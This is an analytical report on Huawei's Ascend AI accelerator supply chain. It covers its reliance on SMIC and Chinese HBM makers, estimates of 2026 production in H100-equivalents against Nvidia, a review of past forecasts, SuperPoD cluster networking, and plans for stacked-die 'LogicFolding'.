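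Those estimates depend on deciding which obscure companies belong to Huawei, and the ownership is unclear. Patel and colleagues, for example, call SiCarrier Huawei's creation, while Reuters calls it "Huawei-backed" and CSIS "Huawei-linked". According to 3DTested, its main investor is Shenzhen Major Investment Group, a government fund that supports several ventures associated with Huawei, which is why many observers treat SiCarrier as Huawei's toolmaking arm. So Huawei may direct SiCarrier's work without owning much of it. If the shared definition of vertical integration includes a "closely tied group", SiCarrier probably counts.

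SiCarrier showed etching and deposition tools at a trade fair in 2025, and its subsidiary Long Sight has presented an electronic test instrument five times as fast as earlier Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware. Yuliangsheng, the lithography firm whose machine SMIC is testing, is a SiCarrier affiliate. But two Shanghai state shareholders own Aishengna, which has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. As lithography moved from prototype to production, control of at least some of the work passed from Huawei-linked firms to the city of Shanghai.

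For the products it sells today, Huawei owns the processor and memory designs, the software and the systems that join the chips, but it relies on other companies for manufacturing. SMIC makes the processors. Patel and colleagues write that "all high volume chip production is outsourced to SMIC", though their September 2025 report cited suggestions that the Huawei-linked factories could together outproduce SMIC within a year. In August 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry. The Huawei-linked factories may be making older kinds of chips, running late or producing in secret, but there is no good evidence that they make Ascends in quantity.

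Huawei is a powerful customer in the memory industry. It buys about 90% of the output of Fujian Jinhua, which makes older DRAM, and reportedly backs SwaySure, which is still building its factory in Shenzhen. Industry analyst Jim Handy doubts that SwaySure's planned 28 nm line could make HBM. CXMT, the most important of the three memory makers, is a separate company with outside shareholders, and the third round of the national chip fund invested about $2 billion in it.

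Huawei's Chinese competitors depend on the same suppliers. Cambricon competes with Huawei for SMIC's capacity. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% by 2028, because Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba will all want more. Ahmad and Wagner name Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head as possible beneficiaries of SMIC's newest processes, though they don't report finding chips from either firm made on N+3.

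Price increases in 2026 are evidence that Huawei and its domestic rivals all depend on outside memory suppliers. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Huawei raised the quoted price of a 950DT card by 20–50% in two months, to above 250,000 yuan ($37,255), as HBM costs soared. Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20–30%, and the smaller designers MetaX and Iluvatar made similar increases. A firm that made its own HBM could also raise prices in a shortage, since customers would be bidding for scarce chips. But controlling its memory supply should have given Huawei some protection that its rivals lacked, and its increase was at least as large as theirs.

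Ascend production in 2026 is not vertically integrated, because Huawei doesn't control the manufacture of processors or HBM, the two steps that limit how many chips it can sell. The term better describes Huawei's ambitions and, to some extent, its work on chipmaking tools through SiCarrier. CSIS describes a government programme with Huawei as its effective leader, which fits the evidence better because the state can direct companies that Huawei can't.

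The clearest case is SMIC, which Ahmad and Wagner report is licensing its N+2 and N+3 technology to Hua Hong, a rival foundry, because the government told it to. Neither SMIC nor Huawei has an obvious commercial reason to want this, since the licence gives SMIC a competitor and could give Huawei's rivals another place to have their chips made. For Beijing, it means sanctions on one foundry would do less damage. But the state doesn't always manage to concentrate effort. Chinese chip executives have publicly complained that the country's work on a substitute for ASML is split among too many firms.

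## Production estimates: how many chips Huawei can make

Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend chips it makes, so outsiders estimate the number from the supply of parts. Each chip needs processor dies, memory and a package, and whichever runs out first limits production. Most analysts think that part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so they divide the HBM supply by the amount in each chip, then allow for defects and for the months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip.

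### From memory to chips

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks of foreign HBM that Chinese firms bought before the American limits, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025 Huawei had put about 6.1 million of them into finished chips, with four in each of 300,000 Ascend 910Bs and eight in each of 610,000 910Cs. If packaging ruins one chip in five, making those chips used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would make 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate. Epoch AI adds 150,000 for HBM that it thinks smugglers supplied in 2025, and so expects 430,000 910Cs in 2026.

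Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that the Chinese memory maker CXMT will be starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier. A full year at the higher rate would be 360,000 wafers. But because CXMT reaches that rate only in December, and Epoch AI allows five months from wafer to finished chip, the usable total is about a quarter of that, or 90,000 wafers. Epoch AI gives Huawei 75% of CXMT's output and all of XMC's much smaller output, about 76,500 wafers in total.

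Suppose each wafer holds 500 memory dies, enough for about 62 stacks of eight. Wang and colleagues put CXMT's yield at about 35% for the dies and 70% for the stacking, so roughly a quarter of the stacks work. That gives 1.2 million good stacks, or about 950,000 after packaging losses. At four stacks per chip, that is enough for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, which matches Epoch AI's figure. The match is partly luck, because 500 dies per wafer is a round guess. The result scales with yield, so if CXMT doubled its yield, Huawei could make another 240,000 chips.

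### The 2026 total

Chips of different strengths can't simply be added up, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's FP8 speed by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations a second. The 950 manages about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as 0.505 of an H100. The 910C has no FP8 mode, and Epoch AI compares its FP16 speed with the H100's 989 trillion instead. McGuire puts the 910C at about 80% of the processing performance of an H200, which matches the H100 on this measure. With those two ratios, anyone can rebuild the total:

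| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.8 | 344,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | | 884,000 |

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at 880,000 H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would then be 3.8% of Nvidia's, or up to 6% within Epoch AI's range of uncertainty. Nvidia would make about four times as many chips as Huawei, each with six or seven times the computing power.

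The conversion overstates the 910C's performance on FP8 work. The chip has no FP8 mode, so it has to run that work at its FP16 speed, which makes it worth only about 0.4 of an H100. Counting the 910C at 0.4 would lower Huawei's total to about 710,000.

The growth in chip numbers also overstates the growth in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, so the count nearly doubles in 2026. But most of the 2025 chips were 910Cs, which are faster than the 950s that make up most of the 2026 total. If the 2025 mix was what Patel and colleagues estimated, that year's output was worth about 580,000 H100-equivalents, and computing power grows by only about half in 2026.

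The least certain figures in the model are the 750,000 950PRs, which come from a press report of Huawei's plans rather than an estimate of memory supply, and the 320,000 950DTs, which were due only in the fourth quarter. Huawei's expected revenue gives a rough check on both. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. According to Mint's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a 950PR card sold for about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year and a 910C board for about 90,000. At those prices, the 950PRs and 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate would bring in about 84 billion yuan, or $12.5 billion. That is already more than Huawei expected, without counting 320,000 950DTs at 250,000 yuan each. Huawei may have expected to book few 950DT sales before January.

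At a press session in September, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that the supply of 950PRs was "not very big" and that systems built on the 950DT were still being tested (Huawei, 2026). If no 950DTs were finished in time, Huawei's total would fall to about 720,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of Nvidia's.

### Chinese memory alone, smuggling and 2030

Epoch AI's most pessimistic projection for Huawei counts only chips with Chinese HBM, which amount to about 0.5% of Nvidia's output in 2026. Huawei's output rises to around a million H100-equivalents in 2028, but Nvidia's approaches 100 million, so Huawei's output is still about 1% of Nvidia's. The projection leaves out the 950PR, which has slower memory that is probably also Chinese. Including it would raise the 2026 figure to about 2%, so the 1% estimate is too low if Huawei keeps making chips with slower memory. However, Huawei's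 published roadmap shows no plan to do so in later generations.

Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as its Chinese suppliers provide, Epoch AI estimates that it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. The smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte, and Mint's sources say grey-market HBM already costs several times the normal price. Smaller flows are more plausible. Wang and colleagues think Chinese firms still obtain HBM through companies in third countries. Some of these companies ship partly assembled modules that export rules don't treat as finished chips, and the buyers remove the memory and repackage it.

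In a deliberately generous scenario for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese factories start 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12–18 million H100-equivalents that year, or 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The estimate is rough because it depends on guesses about the Ascend 980, a chip due in 2029.

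As Chinese HBM becomes more plentiful, the main constraint shifts from memory supply toward the amount of computing Huawei gets out of each gigabyte. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as the Ascends that use Chinese HBM, and it gets 2.7 times as much computing out of each gigabyte, so its total computing output is nearly 200 times as large. By 2028 the memory gap narrows to 11 times, but Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so the overall gap is still about 100 times. China can close the memory gap by building memory factories, but computing per gigabyte depends largely on how densely a foundry can pack transistors, and SMIC can't buy the machines that TSMC uses.

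This is also why a faster product schedule may not yield much more computing power. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that Huawei has brought its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward from late 2027 to the first quarter. The 960 is roughly twice as fast as the 950, but Huawei's roadmap also gives it twice the memory. As long as HBM limits production, Huawei could make only half as many 960s as 950s, so total computing power would be about the same.

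### Earlier forecasts and how they fared

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Patel and colleagues called this "significantly off the mark" and estimated that Huawei alone would make 805,000, up from 507,000 in 2024. If they and Epoch AI are right, the official figure was about a quarter of actual production. The higher estimates include chips with TSMC dies and Korean memory. Commerce may have meant to count only what Chinese factories could make, but there is no evidence that it did.

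| Forecaster | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 (all China) | | |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Under 1 million without more foreign HBM | |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | |

McGuire's December 2025 study for the Council on Foreign Relations uses a simpler method. He assumes a number of Huawei chips, multiplies it by their published performance and compares the total with Nvidia's. In his high case, Huawei's total is 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In his median case, it falls to 1% by 2027. He calls the high case double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had published an estimate of 805,000 chips for 2025 three months earlier. He cites their firm, SemiAnalysis, for a 2025 figure of 200,000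 to 300,000, which seems to be a mix-up with their forecast of how many chips CXMT's memory could support in 2026. His "very aggressive" assumption for 2025 was therefore close to what other analysts think Huawei produced.

McGuire's conclusion holds despite the error because even his high case leaves Huawei with a small share. For 2026, his median assumptions give about 650,000 H100-equivalents and his high assumptions give 1.3 million. Epoch AI estimates 880,000.

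Patel and colleagues were too pessimistic about 2026, at least in number of chips. They wrote in September 2025 that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make even a million Ascends the next year. They dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but half of Huawei's planned output uses it. They were too optimistic about Chinese HBM, expecting 2 million stacks from CXMT in 2026, enough for 250,000–300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates only about half as many stacks for Huawei, but these are enough for a similar number of chips because a 950DT needs four stacks and a 910C needs eight.

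Huawei's targets have also changed. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported a goal of up to 1.6 million dies for 2026, including dies already in stock, which is enough for at most 800,000 chips at two dies each. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, the same number as Epoch AI's. The agreement gives the figure some support, but both may partly reflect the same plans. Deployments give firmer evidence about the older chip, the 910C. Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026) reports more than 1,000 systems of the type that holds up to 384 910Cs. If all were full size, they would contain about 384,000 chips, well within the 610,000 910Cs that Epoch AI thinks Huawei made by the end of 2025.

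### Does SMIC have room?

Most of SMIC's capacity has nothing to do with AI accelerators. According to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), SMIC could process the equivalent of 1.117 million 8-inch wafers a month in the third quarter of 2026 and ran at 97.3% of capacity. SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) counts one 12-inch wafer as 2.25 of these, so the total is about 496,000 12-inch wafers a month. Patel and colleagues conservatively put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 60,000 a month for 2026, or about 12% of that total.

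Ascends need only a small part of that 12%. Epoch AI's figure of 1.07 million Ascend 950s would require about 2.7 million good dies, including those lost in packaging. Each wafer holds 143 dies, and earlier estimates of SMIC's defect rate imply a yield of 38–57%, so SMIC would have to process 33,000 to 50,000 wafers over the year, or 2,700 to 4,100 a month. That is 5–7% of its advanced capacity, so on these numbers HBM supply would limit Ascend production long before processor supply did.

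SMIC may not have that much spare capacity. The 950 uses N+3, SMIC's newest process, but the 60,000 includes older 7 nm lines. Phone processors and other AI chips also need the same lines. Cambricon, for example, wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished chip, compared with three on similar TSMC processes, so a wafer that SMIC starts in June would become a chip the following February. If processors or packaging ran out before HBM, Epoch AI's figures for chips with Chinese HBM would be too high.

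Chinese state media treat SMIC's results as evidence that American controls matter less and less. Global Times points to a 123.4% rise in SMIC's third-quarter profit and the $258.4 million the company spent on research. But Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, quotes SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributing unexpected demand to power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. Data centres need these chips too, but SMIC can make them on older processes. Zhao expects a severe shortage of capacity in 2027 that could last until mid or late 2028.

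### Whether Nvidia is the right comparison

China only needs enough chips for its own AI developers, whereas Nvidia supplies the whole world. The largest AI data centre operating in December 2025, xAI's Colossus, had about 275,000 H100-equivalents by McGuire's count. Huawei's estimated 2026 output of 880,000 could fill three data centres of that size. Other Chinese designers add to the supply. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestic AI computing power, which would put the national total near 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

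Huawei says this is not enough. In September Xu told reporters that the company couldn't meet even Chinese demand and so had no plans for large-scale expansion abroad, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. Sellers like to advertise strong demand, but admitting a shortage is less flattering for a company trying to replace Nvidia. His colleague Liao Heng, chief scientist of HiSilicon, expects six or seven Chinese labs to train very large models over the next two years, on clusters of roughly 200,000 to 256,000 chips. If each lab built its own cluster, they would need between 1.2 and 1.8 million chips for training alone. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 320,000 of the version suited to training in 2026, and DeepSeek alone plans to use at least 160,000, The Straits Times reports.

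Beijing has not acted as if it were desperate for computing power. In November it had not let in the roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, equivalent to about two-thirds of Huawei's entire output for the year. Beijing therefore either underestimates the shortage or accepts it for the sake of Chinese chipmakers. McGuire thought in 2025 that refusing the weaker H20 was a bargaining tactic to get better chips, but that explanation works less well for the H200, since Washington had already allowed its export.

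### Secret factories

Outsiders have underestimated Huawei before, and the company has strong reasons to hide what it can make. Epoch AI's model does not include the factories that Patel and colleagues believe Huawei owns.

Most of those factories would make processors, though, and extra processors are little use without memory. Huawei would need a hidden source of HBM to make many more chips than estimated. Rising prices suggest, but don't prove, that it doesn't have a large one. Like the 950DT, the older 910C board became more expensive, rising from about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 110,000 in September.

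The Commerce Department's figure for 2025 was too low by a factor of about four. If Epoch AI's 2026 estimate were too low by the same factor, Huawei would have made 3.5 million H100-equivalents that year, or about 15% of Nvidia's output. China's own supply would then be much larger than estimated, but Nvidia would still be far ahead. A bigger worry is that the estimates aren't independent. Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's HBM wafers from SemiAnalysis, so an error in those figures would also affect Epoch AI's totals.

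### Counting bandwidth instead

H100-equivalents don't account for memory bandwidth, where Huawei compares better with Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that, measured by bandwidth, Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM amount to 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, compared with roughly 0.5% and 1% measured by processing power.

Epoch AI doesn't give the same figure for all of Huawei's 2026 chips, but we can estimate it roughly from the table above. The 950PR has 1.6 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, the 910C has 3.2 and the 950DT has 4. Together, the chips have about 3.9 million terabytes a second, equal to 1.15 million H100s at about 3.35 each. That is between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's output, so the 4% headline figure understates Huawei's output for users who mainly run models. Nvidia's total bandwidth is still about 18 times as high.

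Bandwidth on Huawei's chips also became more expensive during 2026. Epoch AI found that the 950DT matched Nvidia's B300 on bandwidth per dollar, assuming a price of $20,000 for the Huawei chip. At September's price of $37,000, the 950DT provides only about half as much bandwidth per dollar.

### What limits the chain

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the processors that Chinese factories could make. That would be about 4 million H100-equivalents, more than four times what Epoch AI expects. Patel and colleagues conclude that the controls have been effective in constraining Chinese production.

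The memory rule hurts Huawei, but 5 million is too high an estimate of how many 910Cs it could have made without the rule. That many would need at least 40 million HBM stacks, three times the stockpile that Chinese firms rushed to build in 2024. HBM is scarce everywhere, and Huawei would have had to outbid Nvidia, which Epoch AI assumes takes 52% of the world's supply in 2026. Part of China's shortage is also commercial. Wang and colleagues calculate that CXMT gets more than three times as much memory from a wafer of ordinary DRAM as from one of HBM, and at better margins. At the end of 2025 CXMT put only about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers into HBM, and the prospectus for its stock market listing doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect Beijing to press it to switch.

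Even so, the estimates don't fit well with the claim that American controls built Huawei's supply chain. The rules on Nvidia's chips brought Huawei customers, but the rules on memory and chipmaking tools are among the main reasons it can't supply them. Part of the higher prices those customers pay goes to the sellers of Huawei's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), including grey-market dealers in Korean memory.

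## Performance: Ascend chips and clusters against Nvidia's

An Ascend chip's performance in practice depends on the task, the number of chips sharing it and the software. Totals in H100-equivalents miss this because they give every Ascend a fixed value. In raw speed, Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's. They come closer when running trained models than when training new ones, though almost all the evidence on both comes from Huawei or its customers.

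### The chips on paper

The speeds below are for dense arithmetic, in which a chip processes every number. Nvidia's chips also have a sparse mode that skips zeros and doubles the advertised speed. This mode works only when at least two numbers in every group of four are zero (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*).

| Chip | Available | FP8, PFLOPS | FP4, PFLOPS | Memory, GB | Memory bandwidth, TB/s |
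|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 2 | No FP4 mode | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | Late 2023 | 2 | No FP4 mode | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | Late 2025 | About 5 | 13.5 | 279 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 19–22 |
| Ascend 910C | Early 2025 | 0.8 (at FP16) | No FP4 mode | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4 |
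| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 (planned) | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 |

The Ascend figures come from Huawei's roadmap, as updated in September 2026 and reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. Finished chips may perform slightly below these figures. *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026), from the Russian site iXBT, gives the 950PR's FP4 performance as 1.78 PFLOPS, about a tenth below the planned 2.

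Published comparisons often mix dense and sparse speeds. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists the H200 at 4 PFLOPS and the B300 at 10, roughly twice their dense FP8 speeds, but gives dense figures for the Ascends. This makes Nvidia's speed advantage look about twice as large as it is.

The H200 is the most telling comparison for Chinese buyers. The US cleared it for sale to China, but the Chinese government has mostly kept it out. The H200 came out three years before the 950DT, yet it does twice as much FP8 arithmetic and has 20% more memory bandwidth.

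### Why a steady lag can become a wider gap

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. The table is consistent with that gap in 2026, since the 950DT is slower than Nvidia's H100 from 2022 and its bandwidth is between the H100's and the H200's.

If Nvidia's speed doubles every T years, a rival L years behind sells chips that are 2^(L/T) times slower. Del Sozzo and his co-authors at MIT measured T for Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years. A four-year lag therefore means about 7 times less arithmetic speed but only about 2.3 times less bandwidth. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's 950DT at FP4 and has twice the bandwidth, so a lag of three to four years accounts for both gaps. Huawei looks better on bandwidth because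 Nvidia's bandwidth has grown more slowly than its arithmetic speed.

If both companies kept to a steady pace, Nvidia's lead in arithmetic speed would stay near 7 times. It is widening because Rubin is 2.6 times as fast as the B300 at FP4 and arrives about a year later, when the long-run trend would give 1.6 times. Rubin uses a denser TSMC process, and Nvidia has moved its input and output circuits onto separate dies, which leaves more room for arithmetic. Epoch AI put the lead at about 17.5 times by 2027, which is also the ratio of Rubin's 35 PFLOPS to the 950's 2.

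That forecast predates Huawei's annual conference in September 2026, where the company brought forward the release of the 960DT by three quarters and doubled the planned FP4 speed of the 960PR. If Huawei keeps to the new dates, Rubin will be about 9 times as fast as the best Ascend in early 2027. By the autumn it will be 4.4 times as fast at FP4, or about 6 times using the 50 PFLOPS that Nvidia quotes for inference (running a trained model). The forecast of 17.5 therefore looks too high for most of 2027. The gap could widen again in 2028 with Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, which Epoch AI expects to be between one and two times as fast as Rubin.

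Huawei's improvements are mostly at low precision. Xu (2025) promised in a conference speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, that the Ascend 970 would reach 4 PFLOPS at FP8 and 8 at FP4. The 2026 roadmap lowered the FP8 figure to 3.6 and raised the FP4 figure to 14. FP4 is good enough for much inference, but training usually needs more precision. Nvidia's B200, from late 2024, does about 4.5 PFLOPS at FP8 and 9 at FP4. Huawei would be less than three years behind it at FP4 with the 960PR, but would still not have matched it at FP8 with the 970 in 2028.

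The 960DT's memory is the least convincing part of the plan. Its bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second would beat that of the B300, which Nvidia released little more than a year earlier, but Chinese high-bandwidth memory is scarce and, according to Epoch AI, two generations behind the best.

Huawei plans to raise the performance of its Ascend chips from 1 PFLOPS at FP8 in late 2026 to 7.2 with the Ascend 980 in 2029. That would be faster growth than Nvidia's historical average, so the gap would narrow if Nvidia slowed to that average. But SMIC's next process, N+4, should raise transistor density by only about 20%, so most of Huawei's gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Nvidia can use the same methods on denser silicon. TSMC's largest packages are due to grow from 5.5 times the area of the biggest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. Even if Huawei meets its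 targets, the 980's 28 PFLOPS at FP4 would be less than Nvidia's Rubin offers three years earlier.

### 384 chips that act as one

Huawei has mostly answered this by connecting more chips. Charlie Chan, a Morgan Stanley analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), writes that "the effective gap is narrowing" thanks to packaging, optical networks and the joint design of hardware and software.

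The CloudMatrix 384 is the best evidence for his view. It joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks and reaches 300 PFLOPS at FP16. Nvidia's 72-chip rack of B200s reaches about 160, so Huawei's system is nearly twice as fast, but it needs 5.3 times as many chips and uses more electricity.

The network inside it is also good. Like the one in Nvidia's rack, it is non-blocking, meaning every chip can send at full speed at once. Each Huawei chip gets 400 gigabytes a second, while each Nvidia chip gets 900 inside the rack but only about 100 outside it. A job that needs 72 chips or fewer is therefore better suited to Nvidia's hardware, while one that needs 300 chips in constant contact has about four times as much bandwidth per chip on Huawei's.

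### 8,192 chips that can't

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which Huawei announced in 2025 for late 2026, holds up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets and covers about 1,000 square metres. On paper it reaches 8,000 PFLOPS at FP8. Xu said it would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's next rack and 6.7 times its computing power. His processor figure follows Nvidia's practice at the time of counting dies, and each Nvidia chip has two. The rack holds 72 Rubin chips, so Huawei needs 114 times as many chips to get 6.7 times the computing power.

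Huawei can't build a non-blocking network for thousands of chips, so it uses layers. According to Epoch AI, 64 chips share a rack, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight pods. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, but data travelling between distant chips passes through several shared links, any of which can become congested. Huawei advertises 2 terabytes a second of bandwidth per chip, counting both directions, and 16 petabytes a second for the whole system, which is the first figure multiplied by 8,192. Neither figure measures how much data can cross from one half of the system to the other, which Huawei doesn't publish.

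Suppose, as a made-up example, that each chip has to send a terabyte of data in every step of a job, at 1 terabyte a second to nearby chips and 0.1 to distant ones. Communication takes about 1.1 seconds per step if 1% of the data goes to distant chips, and 2.8 seconds if 20% does. The hardware is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the structure of the job and how well the software places its parts on the chips.

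Huawei's own projections suggest a loss of this kind. Xu said the full SuperPoD would train models 17 times as fast as the 384-chip system, but it has 21 times as many chips. Each 950DT would therefore do about a fifth less training work than a 910C does in the smaller system, even though the 950DT can do more arithmetic, at lower precision. Xu may have been comparing different models, which would change the result.

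So far Huawei has publicly shown only a smaller version of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 1,024 accelerators, which it exhibited in July 2026. That is as many as the layered design connects before the last layer of switches, where congestion should be worst. Tom's Hardware could not find the 8,192-chip version on Huawei's website, although Huawei still says the design scales that far. Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026), a Chinese state report in Korean, also gives 1,024 as the previous maximum. Huawei said in September that Atlas 950 systems were already in large-scale commercial use. But ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that China's first cluster built on the 950DT began operating only in mid-November, so some of the earlier systems may have used the 950PR.

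Huawei's next system is also smaller than it first planned. In 2025 Xu described an Atlas 960 SuperPoD with 15,488 chips and 30,000 PFLOPS at FP8. In September 2026 Huawei launched the Atlas 960E with up to 4,096 chips and 8,000 PFLOPS, about a quarter as much (Huawei, 2026). RTTNews' *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026) reports that the analyst Rui Ma noticed the difference. The larger version may still be coming, since Tom's Hardware also describes a 15,488-chip Atlas system.

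A smaller pod may simply be the more sensible product. The 960E can do as much arithmetic as the full Atlas 950 with half the chips, so it has fewer distant pairs of chips to connect. It also turns electrical signals into light a few centimetres from the processor, a technique called near-packaged optics. Huawei says 5,500 of its optical units replace 48,000 conventional modules and double the time the system runs without a fault.

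Huawei also advertises that the 960E has 2.3 times the training performance and 2.5 times the inference performance of the Atlas 950 on models with 10 trillion parameters, according to NDTV Profit's *Huawei Steps Up AI Chip Race With 11 New Chips* (2026). A full 960E has eight times the arithmetic capacity of a 1,024-chip Atlas 950, which would make these gains disappointing, but the same capacity as an 8,192-chip Atlas 950, which would make them impressive. If Huawei compared equal numbers of chips, the gains would be about what the doubled speed of the 960 should give.

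### Models that suit Huawei's network

Large pods suit mixture-of-experts models, a popular kind that DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI lab, builds. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each piece of text, or token, to only a few of them. When a lab spreads the experts over more chips, each chip holds fewer of them, so it reads less from memory for each batch of tokens and can serve more tokens with each reading. That makes up for some of an Ascend's weakness.

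Spreading the experts also creates a lot of traffic, and Epoch AI cites Huawei's figure that 96% of the messages are two bytes long. At that size, the number of messages a chip can send each second matters more than the bandwidth of its links, so Huawei's lower bandwidth is less of a disadvantage. The software still has to keep most of the traffic between nearby chips.

DeepSeek's latest results seem to confirm the benefit of splitting experts across more Ascend chips. When it redesigned its V4.1 Flash model to spread experts over 64 Ascend 950DTs instead of 32, output per chip rose steeply, though DeepSeek improved other software at the same time. But 64 chips fit in a single Huawei or Nvidia rack, so the results don't yet show whether connecting thousands of chips is useful.

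### LogicFolding

Huawei's long-term plan is to stack logic dies, which it calls LogicFolding. SMIC would still make transistors of the 5 to 7 nm class, but two layers would fit nearly twice as many into the same footprint. Some signals would also travel a short distance between the layers instead of through a long wire across the die, which saves time and power.

Huawei also hopes to stack memory on logic. Today data enters a processor along its edges. Doubling a die's length and width quadruples its area and computing capacity but only doubles the length of its edges, so large processors run short of data. With memory bonded to the face of the die, the number of connections would grow in proportion to computing capacity.

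Folded logic is coming to phones first. According to Epoch AI, Huawei says its 2026 Kirin phone chip, which has part of its logic in two layers, has 54% higher density, uses 41% less power and runs at a 13% higher peak clock speed. The first Ascend chip with folded logic is not due until 2030.

Yield explains most of the delay. Epoch AI works from a Kirin die of 137 square millimetres and assumes that 70% of them work. Under the simple yield formula, that implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The same rate gives the following results for larger dies:

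| Die | Area, mm² | Single dies that work | Two-die stacks that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin phone chip | 137 | 70% | 49% |
| Ascend 950 die | 400 | 35% | 12% |
| Near the largest printable die | 800 | 12% | 1.6% |

The figures in the last column apply if the factory bonds dies without testing them first. Some machines can pick out good dies and place them one at a time, which avoids multiplying the two yields. But each placement has to be accurate to about a micron, and a failed bond destroys two good dies. Heat is also a problem for Ascend chips, which draw hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip. Starting with phones is sensible because Huawei sells tens of millions of them and can practise on cheap chips that produce little heat.

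American rules let China buy most bonding machines but restrict some of the tools for deposition and for cutting vertical connections. Those tools matter more when chips have at least three layers, which Huawei would need for its most ambitious goal, a density equal to a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

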